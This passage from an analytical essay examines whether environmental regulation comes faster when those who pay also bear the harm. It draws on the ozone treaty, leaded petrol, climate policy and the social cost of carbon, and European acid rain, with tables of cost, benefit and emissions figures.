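Because so many of the deaths were far in the future, the result might depend on the discount rate. In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, DeCanio (2003) argues that in a sense it did. Officials recognised before the treaty that the economics involved ethical choices about risk and about fairness between generations. They adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, under which any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

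EPA discounted at 2 percent a year, but it also assumed that the value of avoiding a death would rise with incomes by about 1.7 percent a year until 2075, which almost cancelled out the discounting. Avoiding a death 50 years ahead was therefore valued at about $2.6 million today, nearly as much as avoiding an immediate one. At a 6 percent discount rate, it would have been valued at about $380,000.

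The low discount rate explains why the benefits looked so overwhelming, but the treaty passed the cost-benefit test without it. When EPA tested the higher rate of 6 percent, the value of avoided cancer deaths was still twelve times the cost.

The discount rate matters more if people not yet born are left out. At 6 percent, the benefit to Americans then alive shrinks to about $10 billion. The costs shrink too, because industry would pay many of them decades later, so it is no longer clear that the benefits exceed the costs. A government that used a high discount rate and ignored future generations might have hesitated.

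DeCanio's account weakens the overlap claim more as it applies to voters than as it applies to countries. Officials counted people who would never pay for the rule, but, as Sunstein points out in a footnote, they counted only Americans. Including foreigners would only have strengthened a case that was already sufficient.

Official sums also don't measure what the public believed. Sunstein reports that Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after the first warnings, before the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, since one household's sprays make no measurable difference to its own risk. Sunstein attributes the drop to the vividness of skin cancer and to how little people gave up when they stopped using sprays. Many people may also have cut back because they thought the danger was near, although most of the harm was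 far in the future.

### Britain and the countries with less to fear

Britain's reluctance is the hardest ozone case to square with the claim that regulation comes faster when those who pay are also those harmed, since the British and American governments could read the same science about the same cancers. In the last months before the Montreal Protocol, Britain, France and Italy still urged caution. Europe proposed a freeze, the United States proposed a 95 percent cut, and they settled on a 50 percent cut.

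Sunstein's explanation is mostly about costs. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had great influence over the British government. The European public was also relatively indifferent to ozone depletion. American firms had already lost most of their aerosol market in the 1970s, so they had less to protect and more reason to look for substitutes.

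Britain then changed its position, and the vulnerability of British skin cannot explain the change. Imperial Chemical Industries came to see a commercial opportunity in substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community wanted to eliminate CFCs by 2000. The evidence had also improved, as scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and an international panel blamed CFCs for it in 1988. These two developments came too close together to separate their effects, but neither concerns who would be harmed.

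Who finally pays also helps explain industry's attitude. EPA expected controls to use up roughly $1 billion to $3 billion of real resources by 2000. Scarcity would also raise CFC prices, which under the quota system EPA chose would transfer another $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion from consumers to producers. A firm could sell less of a harmful chemical and earn more on each tonne. That gave the chemical companies a reason to accept regulation, though EPA worried that it would also tempt them to delay substitutes.

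People with dark skin had much less to gain. EPA assumed that ozone loss would not cause skin cancer in non-white Americans, although they would pay the same higher prices as everyone else. They would still benefit from fewer cataracts and less crop damage. The difference between continents is larger. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* gives 2020 melanoma rates of 30.1 cases per 100,000 people in Oceania, 0.9 in Africa and 0.42 in Asia. Better detection in rich countries may explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

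Governments in poorer countries asked for easier terms, as the overlap claim predicts. The treaty let them increase their use of CFCs for ten years and then gave them another ten to halve it. A fund that began at $400 million paid them to switch from CFCs, and countries that failed to comply faced trade sanctions. Sunstein suggests that the lower risk of skin cancer for people with dark skin may be relevant here.

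But India and China argued at the time that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs, and so should pay. Most of the countries concerned were poor, had produced few CFCs and had mostly dark-skinned populations, so we can't tell from the negotiations which of these mattered. Money and threats did bring in governments that had little to gain from protecting the ozone layer.

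Later estimates have changed the size of the benefit, but it remains large. According to 2020 figures in EPA's *Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model Estimating Ultraviolet Radiation-induced Health Effects*, full implementation of the treaty, which governments have tightened several times, should prevent about 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

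The number of cancers is more than twice the 1988 estimate for people born before 2075, but the number of deaths is more than a third lower. The new model implies that Americans born from 2040 onwards will suffer no extra skin cancer from ozone loss if countries keep to the treaty. It assumes that people's habits in the sun and the mix of skin types in the population will stay the same.

### Leaded petrol: benefits in the same year as the costs

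Most victims of leaded petrol were already alive and lived near the traffic. The lead in a child's blood begins to fall within weeks of a drop in exposure.

For a national health survey, government researchers measured lead in the blood of thousands of Americans between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were reducing the lead in petrol. Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that the average blood lead level fell 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. They checked for sampling and laboratory errors and concluded that the fall in petrol lead was the most likely cause. A trend over four years can't exclude other causes, such as less lead solder in food cans. But the fall was larger than many experts had expected, and it made the benefit of further cuts much easier to estimate.

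EPA used the survey in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985). The proposed rule cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 grams by January 1986. For that year, in millions of 1983 dollars, EPA compared the benefits with an extra refining cost of $608 million:

| Benefit in 1986 | Value | Compared with refining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | 600 | 0.99 times |
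| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 | 9.7 times |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 | 1.5 times |
| Fuel economy | 187 | 0.3 times |
| Other air pollutants | 222 | 0.4 times |

The children's figure is low because EPA counted only medical treatment and extra teaching for about 170,000 children whose blood lead would otherwise have exceeded 25 micrograms per decilitre, then the official threshold for concern. EPA left out lost earnings and any harm below that level. Grosse and colleagues (2002), in *Economic Gains Resulting from the Reduction in Children's Exposure to Lead in the United States*, later valued the gain in lifetime earnings at $110 billion to $319 billion for each year's group of two-year-olds. Their estimate covers the whole fall in exposure since the 1970s, including lead from sources other than petrol.

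By far the largest benefit went to adults. Less lead meant lower blood pressure, and so fewer heart attacks and strokes. The evidence for this was so new that EPA did not base its decision on it. Without the blood pressure benefit, total benefits were still about three times costs.

The maintenance figure matters most for the question of who pays. Leaded fuel fouled spark plugs and corroded exhausts, so removing the lead would save drivers $914 million on repairs. They would also save $187 million on fuel, against $608 million in extra refining costs. As a group, they would gain money even without counting the benefits to children's health. Payers and victims largely overlapped, but the payers faced hardly any net cost. The lead case therefore can't show how much drivers would have sacrificed for their children's health.

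### Fifty years of harm at home

Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A "Gift of God"?*, describe how the first alarm about leaded petrol faded, although drivers and their children were already breathing the exhaust. In October 1924, five men died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Sales stopped while the Surgeon General, the head of the US public health service, convened a conference and then a committee of experts. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for further study, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, scientists paid by the lead and motor industries did most of that research.

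Those scientists held that some lead in the body was natural, and that it was harmless below a threshold. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view in *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), estimating that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. Until then few parents could have known of the harm, so the delay need not count against the overlap claim. But a firm that feared a concentrated loss had helped to hide the harm, so its influence explains the delay better than any lack of overlap between those who paid and those harmed.

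EPA issued the first American rule on unleaded petrol to protect catalytic converters, not in response to children's blood lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the exhaust gases that cause smog, and they chose to fit catalytic converters, which lead destroys. In January 1973, EPA ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol by July 1974. A separate rule to protect health followed in December 1973, but lawsuits delayed it until 1976.

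The catalytic converter is only partly a counterexample, because the car buyers who paid for it also benefited from less smog. But it does undermine the claim that change came because parents saw the danger to their children and demanded it. Converters needed unleaded fuel, which created a market for that fuel and reduced the cost of further cuts in lead years before EPA counted the benefits to children.

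### Lead exposure in poorer countries today

Lead poisoning has continued after the end of leaded petrol. In *The Toxic Truth*, UNICEF and Pure Earth (2020) estimated that up to 800 million children, about one in three worldwide, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Most lived in poorer countries. The sources of their exposure include crude battery recycling, cookware, paint and adulterated spices.

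*Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) attributed 5.5 million adult deaths from heart disease and strokes in 2019 to lead, about 90 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how strongly lead damages the heart at fairly low doses. Even if the true number were much smaller, the harm would be enormous, and it falls on living people, mostly in the country where the exposure occurs.

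Low income is one likely reason governments have done so little. A family that recycles batteries in its yard may have no other work, and a ministry without laboratories may not know which products are poisonous. In these places, the people who would pay for regulation are largely the same people who are harmed, but they often lack the information and money to act.

Bangladesh shows how quickly this can change when the remedy is cheap. Some processors coloured turmeric with lead chromate, a yellow pigment. Researchers traced the lead in people's blood to the spice and publicised the finding in 2019, and the authorities then warned traders and fined offenders. *Food Safety Policy Enforcement and Associated Actions Reduce Lead Chromate Adulteration in Turmeric across Bangladesh* (Forsyth et al., 2023) reports lead in 47 percent of market samples in 2019 and in none in 2021. The turmeric had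 been harming the people who ate it for decades, but they and their government learned this only in 2019. Stopping was also cheap for the traders, who lost little more than a brighter colour.

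## Climate damage in national accounts: later generations and other countries

The ozone treaty was worth signing even if the United States counted only the benefits to Americans already alive, because the harm was enormous and the remedy was cheap. When the US government considered the Kyoto Protocol ten years later, the estimated costs to the country exceeded the benefits to Americans then alive.

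### What Kyoto would have cost Americans

Sunstein took his estimates from *Warming the World*, a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They are in billions of 1990 dollars:

| | United States, if all parties comply | United States, if it complies alone | World, if all parties comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 12 | 0 | 96 |
| Costs | 325 | 325 | 217 to 338 |

The world's costs can be lower than America's because Russia and eastern Europe would have earned money by selling emission permits. The estimated benefits are small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming in 2100 by only 0.03°C. China and India had no limits, and rich countries had promised to cut their emissions only slightly below 1990 levels.

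The zero in the middle column is Sunstein's assumption. A tonne of carbon dioxide cut in the United States slows warming as much as a tonne cut anywhere else, so Americans would have gained something by acting alone, though far less than $325 billion.

Americans would have received $12 billion of the $96 billion in benefits, or one eighth. Even a president who valued foreigners exactly as much as Americans would have rejected the treaty, because its benefits of $96 billion were less than its cost of $325 billion. The small domestic share fits the usual explanation for the American refusal, but it isn't needed to explain it. Whether the payers are also the victims would affect the decision only if the treaty were cheaper. With unrestricted permit trading among all countries, the cost would have fallen to $59 billion for the world and $91 billion for the United States. The world would then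 have gained, while Americans would still have lost $79 billion.

Estimates of the cost to the United States varied widely. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits. Sunstein also cites an early Clinton administration study that put the cost to the average family at $70 to $110 a year, and an industry-funded study that put it at $2,700. He considers the industry figure wildly inflated, but it received a lot of publicity.

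### Vulnerable countries and easy targets

Nordhaus and Boyer also estimated how much different countries would lose from 2.5°C of warming. Set beside emissions in 2000, their figures show the two largest emitters with little to fear:

| | Loss as a percentage of national income | Percentage of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4.93 | 5.6 |
| Western Europe | 2.83 | 14.0 |
| United States | 0.45 | 20.6 |
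| China | 0.22 | 14.7 |
| Russia | −0.65 (a gain) | 5.7 |

These numbers partly explain why Britain, which was slow to act on ozone, pushed for limits on greenhouse gases. Western Europe stood to lose six times as large a share of its income as the United States. Britain's target was also easy to meet. It had promised to cut emissions 8 percent from 1990 levels, and by 1997 they had already fallen 5 percent. Germany had promised the same cut, and its emissions had already fallen 10 percent because East German industry collapsed after reunification. The high potential damage and easy targets make both countries pushers in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme.

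Russia expected to gain from warming, yet it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Its target allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, and its emissions had since fallen by 30 percent, so it had a large surplus of permits to sell.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part from 2008 to 2012 complied, nine of them only by buying permits or credits. Sunstein had expected most European Union members to miss their targets, and in 2003 Spain's emissions were 42 percent above their 1990 level, against a permitted rise of 15 percent. The recession after 2008 and the eastern countries' surplus permits made compliance easier, so it is weak evidence of sacrifice.

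The figures in the damage column are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Nordhaus and Boyer thought gradual warming of 2.5°C would have almost no net effect on the American economy, so nearly all of the 0.45 percent is an allowance for catastrophe. According to Orszag and Dinan, the model represented catastrophe as a single probability of losing a quarter of world income, based on a survey of experts. It then divided that loss among countries in line with other damage estimates. The domestic share depends heavily on that division, which nobody could check against experience.

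### Two replies to Sunstein

Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, draws on his time as an American official between 1992 and 2001 and recalls no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis that did much to set climate policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the Senate. When one of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, the president reportedly answered that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw heard this from three people who were there, and they disagree about the exact words.

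This testimony weakens Sunstein's account more than Magraw's general objections to cost-benefit analysis do. Sunstein replies that officials and senators needed only a rough sense that the treaty would cost a lot and deliver little. That is plausible, but much harder to test than a claim about the figures a minister was given.

Magraw also thinks the comparison with ozone is misleading, because the uncertainties about climate were far greater and the gap between short-term winners and losers was wider. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so much of Kyoto's value might have come from later treaties that it made possible. The $12 billion figure excludes the value of those treaties. Sunstein concedes that Kyoto might have had this effect but does not estimate its value.

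Orszag and Dinan, who worked at the Congressional Budget Office, accept that perceived national costs and benefits matter but criticize Sunstein's proposed remedies, a global permit market and payments to bring in China. A permit market lowers the total cost of cutting emissions, but it doesn't change which countries suffer from warming. To attract China, the treaty would have to give it enough permits to cover its expected growth and give fewer to countries like the United States, which would improve China's ratio of benefits to costs by worsening America's.

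They allow one exception in a footnote, which is that a global scheme that produced much larger cuts could change the benefits too. This matters, since Kyoto's benefits were small largely because so many emissions lay outside it. They still think the case for insurance against catastrophe would be more likely to persuade Americans. Extreme damage in one region could spread to others, so a rich country could not count on escaping it.

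### How economists price a tonne of carbon dioxide

Economists have spent decades putting a price on climate damage, despite Magraw's claim that cost-benefit analysis cannot take account of external costs because it relies on market prices. The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

To calculate it, analysts project population, income and emissions for a century or more, often as far as 2300. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. Damage functions, which are equations fitted to past evidence, then turn those into losses such as deaths from heat, poor harvests and flooded coasts. The analysts repeat the whole calculation with one extra tonne emitted in a single year. The difference between the two runs gives the extra damage in each country and year, which they discount and add up:

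social cost of carbon = sum over all countries *i* and years *t* of (extra damage in *i* in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A domestic value counts only the damage in one country. The discount rate *r* similarly reduces the weight given to damage to later generations. Suppose an extra tonne of emissions does $1 of damage every year forever. That damage is worth $50 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $33 at 3 percent and $14 at 7 percent. Damage more than fifty years away makes up 37 percent of the total at 2 percent, but only 3 percent at 7 percent.

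Orszag and Dinan cite an estimate that the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide peaks about forty years after its release. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum Warming Occurs about One Decade after a Carbon Dioxide Emission*, later put the peak at about ten years, with most of the warming lasting more than a century. So a 40-year-old who burns fuel today will probably live through some of the harm, but most of the years of harm will come after their death.

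### Official American values since 2010

In 2010 a group from several federal agencies set the first value for climate damage to be used across the American government, by averaging the results of three models. The group counted damage worldwide and estimated that between 7 and 23 percent of it would fall on the United States. The upper figure is America's share of world income, which is correct only if every country loses the same proportion of its income.

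President Trump disbanded the group in 2017. EPA then counted only damage within the United States and added a discount rate of 7 percent. The Biden administration restored the global values in 2021, and EPA replaced them in 2023 using newer models:

| Year of estimate | Whose damage | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | World | 3% | 21 |
| 2017 | United States | 3% | about 6 |
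| 2017 | United States | 7% | about 1 |
| 2021 | World | 3% | 51 |
| 2023 | World | 2% | 190 |

The 2010 value is for a tonne emitted that year, and the others are for a tonne emitted in 2020. They also use different price levels, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the 2017 method with the previous one in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). At the same 3 percent discount rate, counting only domestic damage cut the value to about a seventh. Raising the rate to 7 percent cut it to about a sixth of that.

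The value rose to $190 partly because of newer science and economics, but mostly because of a lower discount rate. One of the models EPA used, from Rennert and colleagues' *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (2022), gives $80 at a 3 percent discount rate and $185 at 2 percent. The newer science and economics therefore raised the value from about $51 to $80, and the lower discount rate raised it from $80 to $185.

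Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, defend the domestic count, arguing that American law and practice normally weigh benefits to the Americans who pay. The usual reply is that if every government did this, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. A domestic figure also tends to miss foreign damage that affects Americans through trade, migration or war. Both sides have a point, but neither argument explains when the government changed its count. The party in the White House changed twice between 2016 and 2021, while the share of damage falling on Americans hardly moved.

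### What the government has done since January 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In 2017 officials had still counted what Americans would lose, but in May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damage unless a law plainly required it.

The administration then targeted the legal basis for regulation, EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Lisa Jackson, who led EPA at the time, called the pollution a serious problem "now and for future generations", as Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* recalls. On 12 February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* withdrew the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard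 for vehicles. EPA called this the largest act of deregulation in American history.

According to Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme, EPA based the repeal on the view that the Clean Air Act gives it no power over pollutants without "immediate and direct local or regional effects". EPA also argues that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The argument about local effects makes proximity in time and place a legal test. Every free-rider can make the argument about small contributions, since almost any single source looks negligible beside the world total. When EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it also argued that the science was too uncertain, but Harvard EELP does not list this among the grounds for the final rule.

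The courts may reject the repeal. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points to a possible conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 Supreme Court decision that led to the finding, and notes that Congress has since built on the authority EPA now disclaims. Environmental groups, eighteen young people and a coalition of 24 states have sued. On 5 October 2026 a federal appeals court refused the young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026).

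EPA is also repealing carbon limits for power stations. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) describes a rule of 17 September that removes the 2024 limits on existing coal, gas and oil steam plants from 16 November. Also on 17 September, EPA proposed repealing the sector's remaining federal greenhouse gas requirements.

### Could a large country gain by acting alone?

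All the official values imply that most of the climate damage a country causes falls on others. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) challenges the conclusion governments usually draw from this.

Most earlier studies compare a country's hot years with its own cooler years, after removing anything that affected the whole world at once, including the effect of a globally hot year. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig looked at the world's average temperature instead. They isolated the part of each year's temperature that could not be predicted from earlier years, which comes from causes such as volcanic eruptions and El Niño, and tracked national incomes over the following decade. A rise of 1°C reduced world output by as much as 12 percent, with the largest effect after about six years. Local temperature had a far smaller effect. They attribute the difference to storms,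 droughts and extreme heat, which global temperature predicts better than a single country's average does.

They put these losses into a standard model of economic growth and compared the results with those from the older method, in dollars per tonne:

| | Older method | Bilal and Känzig |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the world | 151 | 1,056 |
| Damage to the United States | 30 | 211 |

American subsidies for cutting emissions cost an estimated $80 a tonne. A self-interested American government would refuse to pay that on the older estimates of climate damage, but on the new ones it would pay regardless of what China did.

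The domestic share is about 20 percent in both columns, but the total harm is now so large that a fifth of it is reason enough to act. In the ozone case, an even smaller share was enough. If Bilal and Känzig are right, low overlap between payers and victims cannot explain slow climate policy in the United States, unless voters and officials don't believe the damage is so large.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. The world has only one average temperature a year, so the estimate rests on about sixty observations, and a few hot years that coincided with oil shocks or financial crises could distort it. Bilal and Känzig control for past oil prices and growth, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. They also have to infer the effects of lasting warming from brief shocks, although people may adapt to slow changes in ways they can't to sudden ones. Finally, they calculate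 that world income per person would now be 37 percent higher without the warming since 1960, and it would be very surprising if economists had overlooked such a large loss.

Other estimates are very different. Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2024), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, also allow for lasting effects, and find that unchecked warming would reduce world income by roughly a tenth by 2100. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, compared 800 versions of the older method. Among the best-performing versions, those in which heat changes the growth rate were compatible with anything from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain by 2100, while those in which heat changes only the level of income gave losses of 1 to 3 percent.

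Such results can be fragile. *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) was withdrawn by its authors in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan alone had greatly inflated its estimate of future losses. The American domestic cost of carbon could plausibly be well below or well above $80, and the case for unilateral action on climate grounds alone depends on which it is.

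### Cleaner air nearby

Burning less coal and oil also reduces emissions of fine particles that damage hearts and lungs, a benefit that does not depend on estimates of warming. This damage occurs mostly within days or years and mostly within a few hundred kilometres of the source.

Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, estimated what price each of the twenty largest emitters should charge on carbon dioxide for the domestic side benefits alone, leaving out climate damage. These benefits were chiefly fewer deaths from air pollution and less traffic. The average price was $57.50 a tonne, enough to cut those countries' emissions by 13.5 percent. West and colleagues (2013), in *Co-benefits of Mitigating Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions for Future Air Quality and Human Health*, valued the avoided deaths at $50 to $380 a tonne worldwide. For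 East Asia in 2030, they estimated that this value would be 10 to 70 times the cost of the cuts.

EPA estimated in 2015 that the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule for power stations, would cost $8.4 billion in 2030 and bring climate benefits of $20 billion and health benefits from cleaner air of $14 billion to $34 billion. If 7 to 23 percent of the climate benefits went to Americans, the people paying would have received $1.4 billion to $4.6 billion of them, less than the cost. The health benefits alone exceeded the cost, and they would have gone to Americans then alive.

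The government's own figures showed a high overlap between payers and beneficiaries, but the rule never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and rejected its approach in 2022. The Court's objection concerned EPA's legal authority, so the case is weak evidence of what voters wanted, though the states and coal companies that sued did have enough information about smoke.

One objection to counting these benefits is that a government can usually get clean air without cutting carbon dioxide. Scrubbers and filters, for example, achieved much of the reduction in acid rain. The side benefits of climate policy are therefore largest where plants are still dirty, and they shrink as ordinary pollution control improves. This gives India a stronger selfish motive to cut carbon dioxide than Germany has.

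In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency ended its long practice of putting a money value on the health benefits of air pollution rules, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. A government guided by harm to its own citizens would have had reason to stop counting damage in other countries but keep counting these health benefits.

### Harm today, and how it is spread

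Some climate damage has already occurred. *The Burden of Heat-related Mortality Attributable to Recent Human-induced Climate Change* (Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) attributes 37 percent of warm-season heat deaths to human-caused warming, based on data from 732 places in 43 countries between 1991 and 2018. The figure excludes deaths from cold, which warming reduces, so it isn't a net toll. The heat deaths occurred within these countries' own borders and within the lifetimes of many people who had burned the fuel.

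Hsiang and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Economic Damage from Climate Change in the United States*, estimated that each degree of warming would cost the country about 1.2 percent of national income, with the harm spread very unevenly. Under high emissions, the poorest third of counties would probably lose between 2 and 20 percent of their income by the end of the century. The heaviest losses would be in the South, and some northern counties would gain.

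The mismatch is greater between countries. In *Country-level Social Cost of Carbon*, Ricke and colleagues (2018) divided the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide among countries. On their central estimates, India bears about 21 percent, the United States 11 percent and China 6 percent, while Canada, northern Europe and Russia benefit overall. In 2024 China emitted about 32 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, the United States 13 percent and India 8 percent, according to the *Global Carbon Budget*. The damage estimates depend on the same disputed link between local temperature and growth, and the Bilal and Känzig approach would spread the harm more evenly. But nearly every method places most of the damage from any one country's emissions outside its borders.

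### Winners and losers inside countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the conflict that matters in climate policy is domestic. Climate policy takes money and jobs from coal miners, oil firms and heavy industry and gives them to other groups, and they argue that policy depends on which side has more power. They think the standard account, that governments hold back because others would free-ride on their efforts, directs attention to the wrong conflict.

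Both accounts can explain many of the same events. The Senate resolution of 1997 opposed any treaty that exempted developing countries, which looks like fear of free-riding. But one of its two main sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia, and a senator protecting miners would have made the same demand, knowing that China would refuse.

Aklin and Mildenberger therefore look for cases where the two accounts' predictions differ. If governments worried mainly about free-riding, they would make their own cuts depend on other countries' cuts. Yet Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon dioxide in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The European Union and Japan still ratified Kyoto after the United States abandoned it in 2001.

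Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that governments can free-ride without responding tit-for-tat to each other's cuts. If damage rises in proportion to emissions, as in Mäler's acid rain model, a selfish government makes the same small cuts whatever others do. Their point is correct, so the absence of tit-for-tat proves little about whether governments are free-riding.

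The size of the emissions cuts is a better test, because a government acting only in its national interest would pay no more to cut the last tonne than the damage that tonne would do at home. Sweden produces about 0.6 percent of world income. If it suffered the same share of climate damage, EPA's 2023 value would justify spending about a dollar a tonne, and Bilal and Känzig's about six. Sweden's carbon tax is well over $100 a tonne, so the government must have had reasons beyond national self-interest. The tax also raised revenue, and for many years industry paid a much lower rate than households, as one would expect if organised groups that stood to lose from the tax shaped the law. California passed limits roughly as strict as Kyoto's in 2006, which poses a similar puzzle for Sunstein.

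Changes within a single country are also informative, because its politics change while its exposure to warming stays nearly constant. The United States adopted the endangerment finding in 2009, cut the official carbon value in 2017, restored it in 2021 and had abandoned both the finding and the value by 2026. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy without a single Republican vote, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of them. No foreign government's policy changed on that schedule. This is strong evidence that domestic conflict drives the swings, but weaker evidence about why the conflict exists, because the Senate, which split over climate, had approved the ozone treaty unanimously when the harm to Americans looked far larger than the cost.

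Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020), in *The Domestic Politics of International Climate Commitments*, compared the pledges countries made under the Paris Agreement of 2015. More vulnerable countries promised more, and countries that earned more from coal promised less. Pledges are easy to make, and vulnerable countries are often poor ones that hoped for aid in return. Still, the results are consistent with both explanations, which are more alike than the papers' titles suggest. A coal company's shareholders pay heavily for climate policy and gain no more from a stable climate than anybody else, so the conflict Aklin and Mildenberger describe is also a case of low overlap between those who pay and those harmed, but within one country instead of between countries.

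## Acid rain and pollution near borders: what the statistics show

Acid rain allows a clearer test than climate change, because estimates of who will lose from climate change rest on projections that nobody can check yet. Sulphur usually comes down within a week of leaving the chimney, and the European monitoring programme that supplied figures for Mäler's acid rain game estimated where it landed.

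### Where Europe's sulphur landed

Murdoch and Sandler, in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, a working paper of 1994, reproduce the programme's 1985 figures for 26 countries. For four of them the figures work out as follows, with weights in thousands of tonnes of sulphur:

| | Share of own sulphur that landed at home | Share of fallout that came from abroad | Sent to the other 25 countries | Received from them |
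|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 23% | 89% | 8 | 94 |
| Sweden | 29% | 80% | 34 | 176 |
| West Germany | 30% | 54% | 439 | 415 |
| Britain | 26% | 13% | 367 | 71 |

Britain sent its neighbours five times as much sulphur as it received from them, and more than half of its emissions fell in the sea or outside the region. Norway received twelve times as much as it sent.

Britain was the largest single source of Norway's acid fallout, at 20 percent, but supplied only 9 percent of Sweden's. East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union together supplied 43 percent of Norway's and 45 percent of Sweden's. The Scandinavians had good reason to complain about British power stations, but most of the acid would still have reached them if Britain had emitted nothing.

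Acid can fall for some time before it kills fish, because soil neutralises some of it and microbes in many lakes produce alkali that neutralises more. Meanwhile, a lake can look healthy while the soil around it loses calcium. Once acid arrives faster than soil and lake can neutralise it, the water turns acidic and aluminium washes in from the land. Some fish are poisoned and others starve. Works in Progress describes trout that starved because acidic water had dissolved the skeletons of the tiny creatures they ate.

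A tonne of sulphur does more damage where the soil and rock neutralise less acid. Much of southern Norway and Sweden has thin soil over granite, which neutralises little, while the chalk and limestone of southern England neutralise a lot. The 26 percent of Britain's sulphur that landed at home therefore probably caused less than 26 percent of the total damage from that sulphur.

### Britain and West Germany

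West Germany's domestic share by weight was close to Britain's, and in the 1970s both governments resisted binding limits on sulphur. The convention on air pollution that European and North American governments adopted in 1979 set no such limits.

In November 1981 the magazine Der Spiegel announced in a cover series that Germany's forests were dying. The West German government came out in favour of international emissions cuts at a conference in Stockholm the following June, and issued its ordinance on large furnaces in 1983. In *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, a survey of government responses, Wetstone and Rosencranz attribute vulnerable countries' new fear of pollution from abroad to two events, the acidification of Scandinavian lakes and the discovery of forest damage in Central Europe.

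By 1985 Britain and West Germany had each cut their sulphur emissions by about a quarter from the 1980 level. By 1990, according to Murdoch and Sandler's data, West Germany had cut them by 71 percent and Britain by 23 percent.

Germans had come to believe that their sulphur was doing more damage in Germany, although the winds and the share that fell there had not changed. Scandinavian lakes had been losing fish for years without prompting the government in Bonn to act, so this is good evidence that a government gives more weight to harm at home.

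But the damage was smaller than Germans had feared. The forests did not die, and scientists later attributed part of the trees' poor condition to drought, pests and poor soils. In Murdoch and Sandler's data, 27 percent of conifers in Britain had lost over a quarter of their needles, compared with 14 percent in West Germany. Those figures probably date from after the German clean-up, and forest covered 30 percent of West Germany but only 10 percent of Britain. Still, British ministers could have found damaged trees in their own country.

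West Germany also had more to gain from a treaty. More than half of its fallout came from abroad, 21 percent from East Germany alone, so it could not protect its forests without persuading other countries to cut their emissions. Britain produced 87 percent of its own fallout, so it could have protected its lakes without a treaty and would have gained almost nothing from other countries' cuts.

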